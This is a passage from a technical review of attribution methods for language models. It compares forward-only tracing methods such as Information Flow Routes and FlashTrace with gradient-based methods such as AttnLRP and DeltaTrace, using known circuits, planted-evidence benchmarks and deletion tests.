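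Rosser and colleagues choose $k$ by running the model with only the selected attention links and looking for the smallest $k$ at which it still produces the same first two tokens. They don't prune the first three layers, because doing so badly harms the model. On mathematical reasoning of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, this method removed 97 to 99 per cent of the links. On tests with a fact hidden in up to 20,000 tokens of text, it removed 90 to 96 per cent, and the route from the fact to the answer remained visible.

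Stream differs slightly from the other methods because its search for $k$ needs several further runs of the model. It is therefore forward-only in the strict sense only if $k$ is known in advance. The extra runs tie the selected links to the output as a group, but they do not show that any particular link mattered, and Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims. The method also ignores the value vectors, the residual stream and the feed-forward blocks. Rosser and colleagues describe their implementation as slower than they would like, so the benefit they have demonstrated so far is mainly in memory.

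A fixed $k$ also prunes a larger share of the blocks for positions late in the text, because they have more blocks to choose from. In the hidden-fact test, stronger pruning caused failures above 8,000 tokens when the fact was near the end.

### One reverse pass for the whole answer

The count of $M$ backward passes assumes that a gradient method must explain each target token separately. If only the total matters, it can add up the log-probabilities first:

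$$F(x; y) = \sum_{t \in S} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is a single number, so one backward pass is enough. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so gradient times input gives exactly the total of the $M$ separate sets of scores. The same is true of integrated gradients and AttnLRP, whose rules are linear once the forward pass has fixed the activations. None of these methods needs the approximation that FlashTrace uses to merge the target tokens.

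Pan and colleagues give a time of ten hours for integrated gradients on a 5,000-token generation, which is about seven seconds per target token. Adding up the log-probabilities first would replace the 5,000 calculations with one, which should take seconds or perhaps a minute if the activations fit in memory. In their experiments, they instead ran every baseline once per output token and averaged the scores. FlashTrace's 130-fold speedup over IFR is a fair comparison, because clipping prevents IFR from merging the tokens exactly, but it does not show that FlashTrace would have a similar lead over a gradient method used efficiently.

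DeltaTrace, the method of Liang and colleagues, explains the summed log-probability in this way. It uses a single reverse pass to divide up the difference in $F$ between the original and masked runs. The masked run replaces every source token in the prompt with an end-of-text token and keeps the response the same.

An ordinary backward pass uses the slope of each operation at a single point. DeltaTrace uses the secant slope, which is the slope of the straight line between the operation's values in the two runs. In the saturation example from the first section, the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, but the secant slope from 0 to 2 is 0.5. Integrated gradients has to compute many gradients to find this same average.

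If both factors of a product change, the method multiplies each change by the other factor's average:

$$\Delta(PV) = \bar P\, \Delta V + \Delta P\, \bar V$$

Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the value it multiplies rises from 2 to 4. Their product rises by 2.6, from 1 to 3.6. Multiplying each factor's change by the other factor's average attributes 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 of this rise to the value and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to the weight. Treating the two factors equally is a choice, and other divisions would also add up to 2.6. Similar rules cover the softmax, normalisation and feed-forward blocks. At the input, each token's score is the dot product of its slopes with the change in its embedding.

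Liang and colleagues reduce memory use by checkpointing each layer and recomputing both runs' attention weights in blocks, but the attention computation still grows quadratically with sequence length. For linear-attention layers, which replace the matrix of attention weights with a fixed-size state, the method processes the text in chunks of 64 tokens and stores the state at the chunk boundaries.

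By a rough count, this takes at least as much arithmetic as five forward passes: two to run the model, two to recompute the activations, and one for the reverse pass, which can skip the gradients of the model's parameters. Even so, DeltaTrace was slightly faster than FlashTrace with one recursive step, taking 11.40 seconds in total on 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, compared with 12.16. Its peak memory was also lower, at 18.76 GB compared with 21.49 GB. The model's parameters account for about 16 GB of each figure, so DeltaTrace used roughly half as much additional memory.

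### What remains of the speed advantage

LTP, which carries the answer's direction backward through the model, also needs only one forward and one backward pass. Jantsch and colleagues compared it with DePass, which carries a separate vector for each input token forward through every layer and uses no backward pass. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages, LTP was 41 to 63 times as fast as DePass in four models, and its peak memory was at most 11 per cent higher. On Known 1000, which has much shorter prompts, LTP was two to three times as fast.

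| Comparison | Without a backward pass | With a backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 4,096-token texts | FlashTrace: 9.12 s | AttnLRP: 2.63 s |
| Liang and colleagues, 16 examples, Qwen3-8B | FlashTrace: 12.16 s, 21.5 GB | DeltaTrace: 11.40 s, 18.8 GB |
| Jantsch and colleagues, SQuAD, Llama-3.1-8B | DePass: 5,452 s, 17.2 GB | LTP: 129 s, 17.5 GB |

The method with a backward pass was faster in all three comparisons. In the last two, the researchers timed their own method against a rival, and an optimised version of FlashTrace or DePass might do better. The first is more convincing because Pan and colleagues had no reason to favour AttnLRP. None of the comparisons goes beyond a few thousand tokens.

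In principle, leaving out the backward pass should still save time. If a backward pass that skips parameter gradients takes about as long as a forward pass, a forward-only method could take half the time of gradient times input, or a third if the gradient method recomputes its activations. Methods that use only attention weights probably come close to this, because they need little calculation after the forward pass. In methods that compare vectors, the comparisons take up the time saved.

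The comparison is less clear for memory. Jantsch and colleagues warn that LTP's stored activations take a lot of memory on very long texts, and they did not use the recomputation that would reduce this. A forward-only method that scores each layer and then discards it avoids this problem if it also avoids full attention matrices. FlashTrace comes close to this design when it recomputes attention, but DeltaTrace has lower peak memory even though it uses a reverse pass.

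The clearest remaining advantage of forward-only methods is for someone who wants a separate explanation of every target token, for example to see which sentence of a document informed each step of a proof. Summing the log-probabilities removes this information, so a gradient method would have to go back to $M$ backward passes. Attention rollout gives a score for every pair of source and target tokens from one forward pass. FlashTrace merges the target tokens to save time, so it can't score them separately. IFR can, but it takes about half a second per token, which made it slow on the 5,000-token span.

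## Comparison with circuits found by intervention

Researchers have used interventions to find which of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers) matter for two simple tasks. They call such a set of components and its connections a circuit. Running a forward-only method on the same prompts shows whether it picks out the same heads.

### The two reference circuits

The first task is indirect object identification (IOI), as in the earlier sentence ending "John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) replaced the outputs of heads with those from the same heads on contrast prompts, which had three unrelated names, none of them repeated. They used path patching, which sends the replaced vector only to chosen later components and so separates a head's direct effect from its indirect ones. They measured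 the change in the logit difference between the two names.

They found a circuit of 26 heads. These are its main groups:

- **Duplicate-token heads** detect at the second "John" that the name has already occurred.
- **S-inhibition heads** (S for subject) pass this on to the last position, where it changes the queries of the name movers and turns their attention away from "John".
- **Name movers** attend to "Mary" and raise its logit, while **negative name movers** lower it.

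This circuit is an imperfect standard for judging other methods. It includes backup name movers, which take over only when an experimenter disables the ordinary ones, so a method that describes an ordinary run could reasonably omit them. It leaves out the feed-forward blocks, although disabling all of those after the first layer makes the model fail at the task. Wang and colleagues report that the circuit failed their hardest tests.

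The second task comes from Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. For patching, they used the same sentence with a start year ending in "01". They found that seven heads carry the start year to the last position, where the last four feed-forward blocks raise the probability of later years. The full model gave valid years 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones. The difference was still 72.7 points when everything outside the circuit received the "01" input. When the circuit received it instead, invalid years had 36.6 points more probability than valid ones.

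### What the routes contain

Ferrando and Voita ran Information Flow Routes (IFR) on both tasks with a threshold of 0.03. They counted a head as active on a prompt if at least one of its connections passed the threshold, and recorded how often each head was active. On IOI, the routes consisted largely of heads from the known circuit, but several heads outside it were active on nearly every prompt. On greater-than, the known heads were among the most active, again with many others. Ferrando and Voita show the overlap in plots but do not report precision or recall.

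The extra heads are not necessarily mistakes. IFR identifies whatever contributed to the model's states, including heads that do routine work in any sentence, while patching identifies only what differs between two prompts. To get closer to what patching finds, Ferrando and Voita also traced the three-name prompts and subtracted the activation frequencies. A head active on 98 per cent of both kinds of prompt, for example, has a difference of zero and drops out. This subtraction removed the generic heads from the IOI results.

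Using contrast prompts restores some task-specificity, but someone has to write them, which is the manual work IFR was meant to avoid. The scores still don't depend on the predicted token, so a head that becomes more active when a name is repeated stands out whether it raises or lowers Mary's logit.

Subtracting frequencies also misses changes in what a head carries. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, previous-token heads copy "John" to the position after its first mention, where later heads use it to detect the repetition. Ferrando and Voita found these heads important for both kinds of prompt and concluded that they were not specific to IOI. But a head can be equally active on both prompts while copying different names. Patching can detect this difference because it replaces the head's vector from one prompt with its vector from the other.

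The routes are fast to compute. Ferrando and Voita report 5 seconds for a batch of 50 IOI examples, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an algorithm that automates patching. They took the 8-minute figure from the ACDC paper, so the roughly 100-fold difference does not come from a controlled comparison. It also applies only to patching each connection separately, because gradient approximations to patching need only a few passes to cover all connections.

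### The dispute over contrast prompts

Ferrando and Voita argue that patching is fragile because its results depend on a human-chosen template. Their evidence comes from the greater-than task, where they used Hanna and colleagues' "01" prompts as the contrast. The heads that mattered for the original prompts were just as active on these prompts, so subtraction removed them. They say this contradicts the earlier study but is to be expected, since choosing a year after "01" still requires a greater-than comparison. When they used "00" instead, the greater-than heads became less important.

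However, the result with "01" doesn't count against patching. Hanna and colleagues chose "01" so that a patched component would keep working and boost every year above 01, including the wrong ones between 02 and 32. A contrast can work well for patching, which requires the heads to carry a different year, and still be useless for subtracting frequencies, which requires them to be less active.

Tokenization also complicates the "00" prompts. GPT-2 normally reads "1732" as two tokens, "17" and "32", but "1700" as one, so Hanna and colleagues excluded single-token years. Unless someone split the tokens by hand, a "00" prompt has no separate token for the last two digits. The greater-than heads normally attend to that token, so its absence could make them less active even if the model still compared the years.

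A more general reply is that the contrast specifies the question. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), states that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. If we replace a name in the IOI sentence with a random one, we are asking why the model chose the correct name over a random name, not why it produced the correct name at all. Results should change when the question changes, just as logit contributions change with the choice of foil. *MIB* therefore fixes the contrast for every example so that all methods are tested on the same question.

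Ferrando and Voita are still right that a contrast hides whatever the two prompts have in common. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) give an example in *The Same But Different*, where a small Qwen2 model had to complete sentences with the past tense of a verb. Path patching between present and past identified two heads that favour past-tense verbs in general, but it did not explain how the model selected the verb. The researchers then measured how strongly each head promoted the verb in either tense and found three more heads, which copy the verb. Disabling these three lowered the correct English verb by an average of 142 places in the model's ranking, while disabling the two past-tense heads left its rank almost unchanged.

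### Larger and more generic circuits

Zhang and colleagues used both IFR and path patching to compare how models handle English and Chinese. They needed IFR, which doesn't use contrast prompts, because Chinese verbs have no past-tense form, so they could not build a matching pair of sentences. They found that IFR tends to give larger circuits with more generic components than path patching does.

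Their results show how much generic activity there can be. In the multilingual model BLOOM-560M, head activation frequencies on English and Chinese IOI had a correlation of 0.72. The correlation was still 0.48 between English IOI and the English past-tense task, which they chose as an unrelated control. Without the control, the 0.72 would have looked like stronger evidence of a shared IOI circuit than it is.

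The two methods mostly agreed on the study's main claims. For example, one of the past-tense heads found by path patching was often active under IFR in English but not in Chinese. Path patching also confirmed that BLOOM uses nearly the same heads for IOI in both languages. IFR was useful here for comparing overall patterns, and path patching for identifying what particular heads did.

### Testing circuits by intervention

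Agreement with known heads does not show whether IFR's connections are enough to produce the behaviour. Mueller and colleagues tested this on several models and tasks. They kept the highest-scoring connections, patched all the others with counterfactual activations, and measured the proportion $f$ of the original logit difference that remained. With $f(k)$ as the result when a proportion $k$ of the connections is kept, their score is

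$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)| \, dk$$

A score of zero is perfect. The integral was approximated from ten circuit sizes, so a method that recovers nothing until every connection is included scores about 0.75.

The table compares IFR with edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP estimates the effect of replacing a component's output with either an average activation or the activation from the counterfactual prompt. To do this, it multiplies the change in that output by the gradient of the logit difference.

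| Task and model | Random | IFR | EAP, average | EAP, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

IFR did much better than chance on arithmetic and on GPT-2 small, the model in which Ferrando and Voita had found the known heads. On IOI in the two largest models, it did worse than random selection, and again on a private test set.

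The last column has an unfair advantage because that method uses the same counterfactual prompts as the test. EAP with average activations lacks this advantage but still beat IFR in all eleven combinations of task and model, including six on multiple-choice questions. Unlike IFR, it uses the gradient of the logit difference between the two answers. Its better results are some of the best evidence that tying scores to the output helps to find the components behind a particular behaviour.

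The comparison only partly isolates the effect of output grounding, because the methods differ in other ways and Mueller and colleagues had to adapt IFR. In their graph, each earlier component connects directly to each later one, so the adapted method compares many separate outputs with a state. The original IFR treats most of these outputs as a single residual vector. IFR's poor scores may therefore partly reflect the adaptation.

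IFR did better in a test by Mueller and colleagues, who trained a small model to implement a known IOI circuit and measured how well each method ranked the true connections above the others. IFR scored 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. This matched the version of EAP with integrated gradients that did best overall on the other tests. But patching each connection separately scored only 0.28, so it is hard to know how much weight to give results from this model.

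### Credit for a repeated name

Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK, which traces signed credit back from the answer's logit, on 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. With the best of six versions of the method, the indirect object ("Mary" in our example) had the highest score on 97 per cent of the prompts. For two other versions that also trace queries, keys and values, the figures were 64 and 51 per cent, mainly because they gave too much credit to the marker at the start of the text. Leaving out the marker raised both to at least 98 per cent.

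Ranking "Mary" first is a fairly easy test, since the model copies the answer from the prompt and a method can succeed by crediting the matching word. For a harder test, Chen and colleagues traced the logit of the wrong answer, "John", minus that of "Mary", and compared the two mentions of "John". The second mention could supply the name to copy, but it also triggers the heads that suppress that name.

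The second mention received 7.3 per cent of the total positive credit, while the first received 22.2 per cent. In control prompts with three different names, the name in the second mention's position received 23.9 per cent when it was the target and 8.7 per cent when another name was. Repetition reduced the second mention's credit to about the level of an unrelated name. In three of five Pythia models of similar or larger size, its credit was negative, reaching −39.6 per cent in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

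IFR's scores are unsigned, so they can't identify this pattern as suppression. A low score for the second mention could mean that the model hardly used it, and a high score could come from the heads that suppress the name.

UNPACK also recovered the connections between known heads. When Chen and colleagues traced which earlier heads had affected the name movers' queries, an S-inhibition head typically ranked first. The two other connections they checked also appeared in at least 95 per cent of traces, with a median rank of 3 or better. These rankings included only attention heads after the first layer and only the type of input that Wang and colleagues had identified. Chen and colleagues warn that without these restrictions, feed-forward blocks and early heads can score highly just because many paths pass through them. All their tests used IOI, so the results do not show how well the method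 works on a task whose circuit is unknown.

### Ordinary text in Llama 2

Ferrando and Voita found several previous-token heads in Llama 2-7B on ordinary text. They defined these as heads that take more than half of their contribution from the preceding token in at least 70 per cent of cases. Almost all of them were by far the most important heads in their layers. Other important heads, mostly in the lower layers, merge subwords. When a word is split into several tokens, these heads bring information from its earlier tokens to the later ones.

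Some heads were specialised. The most important heads for addition were among the least important on general web text, and different heads stood out for code and for languages other than English. Ferrando and Voita checked some of these heads by examining which tokens their weight matrices promote. Heads active on code promoted tokens such as "Xcode" and "iPhone", and heads active on non-English text promoted non-English tokens. This gives the importance scores some support from separate evidence, the weights, but it doesn't show that the model needed the heads for its predictions.

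These results have no ground truth, because researchers have not mapped by intervention which heads Llama 2 uses for ordinary sentences, and an arbitrary sentence has no obvious contrast to test against. Disabling a head and measuring the effect on next-word prediction would be only a partial check, because IFR's scores do not measure that effect. The high rank of previous-token heads may also be partly due to the threshold, which favours heads that copy from a single position.

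Patterns of component importance also followed the current token's part of speech more closely than the next token's. Ferrando and Voita suggest that lower layers process input generically and only higher layers prepare the output. That may be true, but a score that measures how states are built, without reference to the prediction, could produce the same pattern.

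## Tests in which the place of the evidence is known

Nobody knows for certain which words a model relied on in ordinary text, so testers hide a made-up fact in a long text on other subjects, ask the model about it, and check whether an attribution method gives high scores to the words that state it. If the model correctly repeats a made-up number, it almost certainly got it from the text. These tests concern input tokens, whereas the circuit comparisons concerned heads and the connections between them.

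### Counting the planted tokens

Pan and colleagues used three kinds of task from RULER, a benchmark for models that read long texts:

- Needle tasks insert sentences like "The special magic number for X is Y" into a collection of essays. The multi-query versions ask for the numbers of two, four or eight different keys X. The multi-value versions ask for two, four or eight numbers that share one key.
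- Variable-tracking tasks spread statements such as "X1 = V" and "X2 = X1" through filler text, and the model has to follow the chain of assignments. Every statement in that chain counts as evidence.
- The HotpotQA task mixes the paragraphs that support an answer with unrelated ones. This evidence comes from a real data set and is not made up.

Qwen-3 8B wrote out its reasoning and then answered. Pan and colleagues kept 100 correct answers for each task, or 66 for HotpotQA, which was harder. Each attribution method explained the answer, and they ranked the input tokens by score, ignoring the scores of generated tokens. If $S_{gt}$ is the set of planted tokens and $S_{top}$ is the highest-scoring 10 per cent of input tokens, the recovery rate is

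$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{|S_{top} \cap S_{gt}|}{|S_{gt}|}$$

A random ranking would score about 0.10.

The recovery rate is the share of the evidence tokens that the method ranks in the top 10 per cent. This is usually called recall, though Pan and colleagues call it a measure of precision. Suppose a text has 1,024 tokens, including two planted sentences of 16 tokens each. A recovery rate of 0.47 then means that 15 of the top 102 tokens are evidence and 87 are not. The highest possible rate can also be below 1. Eight planted sentences of this length have 128 tokens, and only 102 of them fit in the top 10 per cent, so even a perfect ranking would have a rate of 0.80.

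### Information Flow Routes against AttnLRP

The table gives recovery rates for four of the study's six methods. The masking column is for a version of deletion that masks one sentence at a time and gives every token in that sentence the same score.

| Task | Masking sentences | IFR | AttnLRP | FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needles, 2 keys | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.215 | 0.483 |
| Needles, 4 keys | 0.090 | 0.328 | 0.204 | 0.413 |
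| Needles, 8 keys | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.076 | 0.075 |
| Needles, 2 values | 0.255 | 0.575 | 0.254 | 0.556 |
| Needles, 4 values | 0.161 | 0.452 | 0.243 | 0.516 |
| Needles, 8 values | 0.080 | 0.179 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Variables, 2 hops, 3 parallel chains | 0.060 | 0.136 | 0.212 | 0.698 |
| Variables, 4 hops | 0.027 | 0.253 | 0.229 | 0.755 |
| Variables, 6 hops | 0.051 | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.659 |
| Variables, 10 hops | 0.011 | 0.155 | 0.173 | 0.514 |
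| HotpotQA | 0.329 | 0.268 | 0.189 | 0.384 |

The fairest comparison here between a forward-only method and one with output grounding is between IFR and AttnLRP, because Pan and colleagues ran both once per answer token. IFR did better on seven of the eleven tasks, AttnLRP did better on three, and they tied on one. IFR's lead was largest on needle tasks with two or four facts, where its rate was 1.6 to 2.3 times AttnLRP's.

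IFR does not use the predicted token, but this evidently did little harm on these retrieval tasks. The likely reason is that the model has to copy a number from the text. The vector copied from that number may both make up much of the final state and raise the answer's logit, as in the earlier example with the direction (1, 0). IFR lacks this advantage when the words that decide the answer are not the ones the model copies.

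With eight keys, IFR's rate fell to 0.012 and AttnLRP's to 0.076, both below the 0.10 expected from a random ranking. The number of planted facts can't be the only cause, because all six methods did better with eight values for one key, a task that also has eight facts to find. A question about eight keys has to name them all, so words from the question may have taken many of the top ranks. That would also explain how a rate can be far below 0.10, which happens only if something consistently pushes the planted tokens down the ranking. Pan and colleagues do not discuss this result.

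The paper says that the other methods get worse as the context grows, which this table can't show. Its tasks vary in the number of facts and the length of the chains, but according to the appendix, they all used a text of 1,024 tokens. The same appendix also mentions needle texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

### Reasoning tokens absorb the scores

Masking sentences did worse than a random ranking on all four variable-tracking tasks, even though masking directly measures the effect on the answer's log-probability. The tester masks sentences in the prompt but leaves in place the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. If that reasoning already contains "X2 = X1, so X2 is 12345", the model can copy 12345 from there, and masking the original statement has little effect.

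Pan and colleagues call this problem information absorption. In a pilot study on variable tracking, generated reasoning received about 80 per cent of the total attribution score, rising to over 90 per cent as the reasoning got longer. The recovery rate for input tokens was 26 per cent when Qwen-3 8B answered directly and below 10 per cent when it reasoned first. The evidence is thin because the pilot used a single example. According to the main text, the scores came from AttnLRP, while according to the appendix, the recovery figures came from the masking method. Both methods have output grounding, so it did not prevent absorption whichever one was used.

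A backward pass has the same problem as masking because it treats the reasoning as fixed input. The model wrote "12345" in its reasoning because of the prompt's contents. A gradient cannot pass through the choice of one token from a list of probabilities, so the backward pass stops at the token's embedding. It can still trace what attention carried from the prompt to the reasoning positions, but it misses the prompt's influence on which tokens the model wrote.

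Whether this is an error depends on which effect we want to measure. If the reasoning stays fixed, the planted statement may have almost no effect on the answer, in which case a low score is correct. If the model could write new reasoning after the statement changed, the answer would probably change too. People who ask which part of a document led to an answer usually mean this second, total effect. To define the score, we therefore have to specify both the output quantity and which parts of the generated text stay fixed.

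### FlashTrace's recursive hop

FlashTrace recovers some of the total effect by attributing the answer to the reasoning, then attributing the reasoning to the prompt. It uses proximity to the summed states of the target span in both steps:

1. Attribute the answer to all the earlier tokens, and scale the scores $w^{(0)}$ to sum to one.
2. Use the scores of the reasoning tokens $T$ as weights to form a new target from their states, $Y^{(1)} = \sum_{j \in T} w_j^{(0)} y_j$.
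3. Weight each source's contributions in the same way, $Z_k^{(1)} = \sum_{j \in T} w_j^{(0)} z_{k \to j}$. The proximity of each $Z_k^{(1)}$ to $Y^{(1)}$, scaled as before, gives a second set of scores $w^{(1)}$.
4. Add the two sets of input scores, but first multiply the second set by the total score that the reasoning received in the first step.

For the input tokens $I$, the result is

$$w_{\text{final}} = w_I^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w_I^{(1)}, \qquad \rho_0 = \sum_{t \in T} w_t^{(0)}$$

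The factor $\rho_0$ ensures that the recursive hop only redistributes what the reasoning had absorbed. Take a made-up case with two planted statements, some filler and two reasoning steps:

| | "X1 = 7" | "X2 = X1" | Filler | Reasoning step 1 | Reasoning step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attribution | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Recursive hop | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
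| Combined input score | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.11 | – | – |

At first, the reasoning gets 0.85 of the score, and the filler ranks above both planted statements. The hop's target gives step 2 more than twice the weight of step 1, because the answer depended more on step 2. "X1 = 7" now ranks first, with a combined score of 0.02 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.36. The hop leaves 0.85 × 0.30, or about 0.26, on the reasoning. Another hop could pass some of this back to the prompt, but Pan and colleagues use only one in their main experiments.

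On variable tracking with two hops and three parallel chains, FlashTrace recovered 0.698 of the planted tokens, compared with 0.136 for IFR and 0.212 for AttnLRP. Its lead was similarly large on the longer chains but much smaller on the needle tasks, and IFR was slightly ahead with two values. We would expect this pattern if the hop matters most when the model works out the answer in stages.

The experiment does not confirm this explanation, because FlashTrace also differs from the IFR baseline in summing the target states before scoring them. Pan and colleagues do not report recovery rates for FlashTrace without the hop, and in their deletion test on MoreHopQA the hop made almost no difference. Explaining the whole answer does matter, since the recovery rate on HotpotQA fell from 0.384 to 0.161 when FlashTrace explained only the last generated token.

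FlashTrace's advantage over AttnLRP on variable tracking is also weak evidence about whether gradients are useful, because only FlashTrace had a recursive hop. A gradient method could add a similar hop by weighting each reasoning token's log-probability by that token's score from the first pass, summing the results, and running one more backward pass from the total. Pan and colleagues did not try this with AttnLRP.

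### CAGE, a sentence-level relative

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, applied the same idea to gradient and masking methods. Their framework, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), usually works with sentences instead of tokens. It uses an existing attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depended on the prompt and on every earlier generated sentence, sets negative scores to zero, and scales the scores for each generated sentence to sum to one. Like Yuan and colleagues' method for questions about images, it then adds up paths of every length, but without a constant that gives longer paths less weight. CAGE passes credit back until all of it reaches the prompt, so it would also redistribute the 0.26 that one hop left on the reasoning in the example above.

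Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic word problems of at least three sentences. They inserted "Unrelated sentence." between the original sentences and treated all the original ones as evidence. Their measure, attribution coverage, is the fraction of original sentences whose share of the total score is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. With four original sentences, each would need 12.5 to 37.5 per cent of the total score to count.

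CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of model and attribution method. The gain depended heavily on the method. Averaged over four Llama and Qwen models, coverage rose from 0.23 to 0.43 for sentence masking but only from 0.42 to 0.45 for integrated gradients. Coverage fell slightly in the other three combinations, all of which used methods based on integrated gradients. These results support tracing back through the reasoning, and they show that this approach does not depend on proximity or on forward-only scores.

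The measure has an obvious weakness because it assumes that a good explanation spreads credit evenly. In a word problem, one sentence may give both numbers the model needs, while another only introduces a character. An accurate method could give the second sentence very little credit and lose coverage as a result. The inserted sentences also have no content, so the test does not show whether a method can tell real evidence from a plausible distraction.

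### Longer texts without reasoning

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), varied the length of the text. They hid a message such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" among unrelated passages and asked LLaMA-2-7B for the password. The methods explained a single token of the answer, so none of the score could fall on written reasoning. Their hit ratio is the share of the total score that falls on the system prompt, the secret message and the question.

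Irrelevant text received more than half of the score even in the shortest prompts, and over 90 per cent in prompts of 10,000 tokens. The hit ratio of every method fell sharply once the text exceeded about 1,000 tokens. These methods included attention rollout, which is forward-only, and two simple gradient methods. Zhang and colleagues did not test IFR or AttnLRP.

A method's hit ratio can fall even when it still ranks all the relevant tokens first. Suppose 50 relevant tokens score 10 each and every irrelevant token scores 1. The hit ratio is 50 per cent with 500 irrelevant tokens and 11 per cent with 4,000, but the recovery rate is perfect in both cases. However, several methods came close to the ratio that equal scores for all tokens would give. That result is more worrying, because it means the relevant tokens scored about the same on average as the others.

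A high recovery rate is easier to achieve as texts get longer. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the top 10 per cent is 1,000 tokens, so a method can recover an entire planted sentence and still leave a reader with several pages to search. Neither measure is enough on its own for long documents.

Zhang and colleagues also found that much of the irrelevant score fell on common function words, punctuation and paragraph breaks. Pan and colleagues report a similar problem with FlashTrace, which can give formatting and connecting words more credit than their meaning justifies. This matters more for someone reading individual highlighted tokens than for someone who only wants to find the right paragraph.

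### Finding the supporting passage

Many applications need to know only which paragraph contains the evidence. A system that answers questions from a set of documents, for example, may have to cite the passages that support each answer, and adding up the scores in a passage can average out errors on single tokens. *Peering into the Mind of Language Models* compares hidden states to find these passages, and reports that the method matched or beat GPT-4 at recognising text that an answer copied word for word and at finding its source. Copied text is the easiest case, however, because ordinary string matching can often find it too.

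In *Attr-Kit*, Sundaresan, Gupta and Mahapatra (2026) compare several signals from a model's activations for this task and introduce a new one, Value Flow. They call the approach "no-decode" because the model generates no extra text to produce its citations. Value Flow did better than the existing activation signals across several data sets and model families. On average, its accuracy was 1.4 times that of citations written by the same model. With models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the activation methods also came considerably closer to the accuracy of much larger models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

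Sundaresan and colleagues also estimated the highest accuracy each signal could reach if an oracle that knew the right answers selected the best part of it. All the signals contained enough information for nearly perfect attribution, and Value Flow reached this upper limit with the fewest layers. This suggests that poor results from activation methods come mainly from how they select and combine the numbers, rather than from missing information in the forward pass.

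Their task is to find the passages that support the response, which may not be the ones the model relied on. A model may answer from memory even though the prompt contains a passage with the same information. Citing that passage would be correct if the goal is to let a reader check the answer, but it would misrepresent how the model produced it.

### Evidence outside the planted place

HotpotQA has this problem too, because its questions are about real people and events that the model may have encountered in training. Keeping only the correct answers does not remove these cases. The made-up numbers and passwords avoid the problem, since the model could hardly know them in advance, but planted evidence has other limits.

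The model needs the question as well as the planted sentences. In a text with several magic numbers, for example, the question determines which one is correct. Zhang and colleagues count the question and the system prompt as relevant, while Pan and colleagues count only the planted sentences. Under Pan and colleagues' measure, a method that rightly gives the question's tokens high scores gets no credit for them, and those tokens may push planted ones out of the top 10 per cent.

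The model also may not need every planted token. It could answer from the key and the number alone, without using "The special magic". If the key and the number make up 10 of a sentence's 16 tokens, a method that credited exactly those 10 would find the other 6 only by chance. Its recovery rate could be as low as 0.63, even though it had identified every token the model used.

The model may also use text that the test treats as irrelevant. In one of Walker and Ewetz's examples, a model had to list three of the five facts in its prompt, and it listed facts 2, 3 and 5. When CAGE explained only the last two items, it gave credit to fact 2 as well. Walker and Ewetz suggest that the model was keeping track of what it had already listed to avoid repeating it. They did not test this by changing fact 2 and having the model write the list again, but the explanation is plausible. A score based only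 on facts 3 and 5 would count the credit for fact 2 as an error.

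## Tests that delete or replace input tokens

These tests delete or replace words in the input and measure how the output changes. If an attribution method correctly ranks words by how much the model relied on them, deleting the highest-ranked words should lower the probability of the answer faster than deleting other words. The tester doesn't need to know where the evidence lies, so the tests work on any text, including film reviews and maths problems. But they have produced conflicting results for Information Flow Routes (IFR), which did worse than a random ordering of the words in one study and much better than AttnLRP in another.

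### Deletion curves, recovery and rank correlation

The RISE score of Pan and colleagues comes from a deletion curve. They replace the highest-scoring 5 per cent of the input with a neutral token such as padding, then the next 5 per cent, and so on until nothing is left. After each of the $K = 20$ steps, they record the probability $f_k$ that the model still gives its original response, and average the results:

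$$\text{RISE} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k$$

A lower score is better. If a test had only four steps, a method that ranked the evidence first might produce the values 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which average 0.1. A method that ranked it last might produce 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, which average 0.6. The steps are coarse for long texts. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the first step deletes 51 of them, so it makes no difference whether a method ranked the decisive token 1st or 50th.

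Yuan and colleagues also run the test in reverse, which is called insertion. They start from an empty input and restore the highest-scoring tokens first, so a higher average is better.

MAS adds a penalty to RISE if the sizes of the scores don't match their effects. When the deleted tokens have 70 per cent of the total score, for example, the probability should have fallen by about 70 per cent. (The formula in the paper compares the probability with the share of the score already deleted. That would give a penalty of at least 0.49 in one case where Pan and colleagues report 0.095, so their calculation almost certainly used the share that remained.)

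Jantsch and colleagues explain a single answer token and evaluate the word ranking with two curves. *Disruption* is the average probability of that token after they replace the embeddings of the highest-ranked words with zeros. *Recovery* is the average when they keep only the highest-ranked words and zero the rest. A good ranking has low disruption and high recovery. The total score is recovery minus disruption, in percentage points of the original probability.

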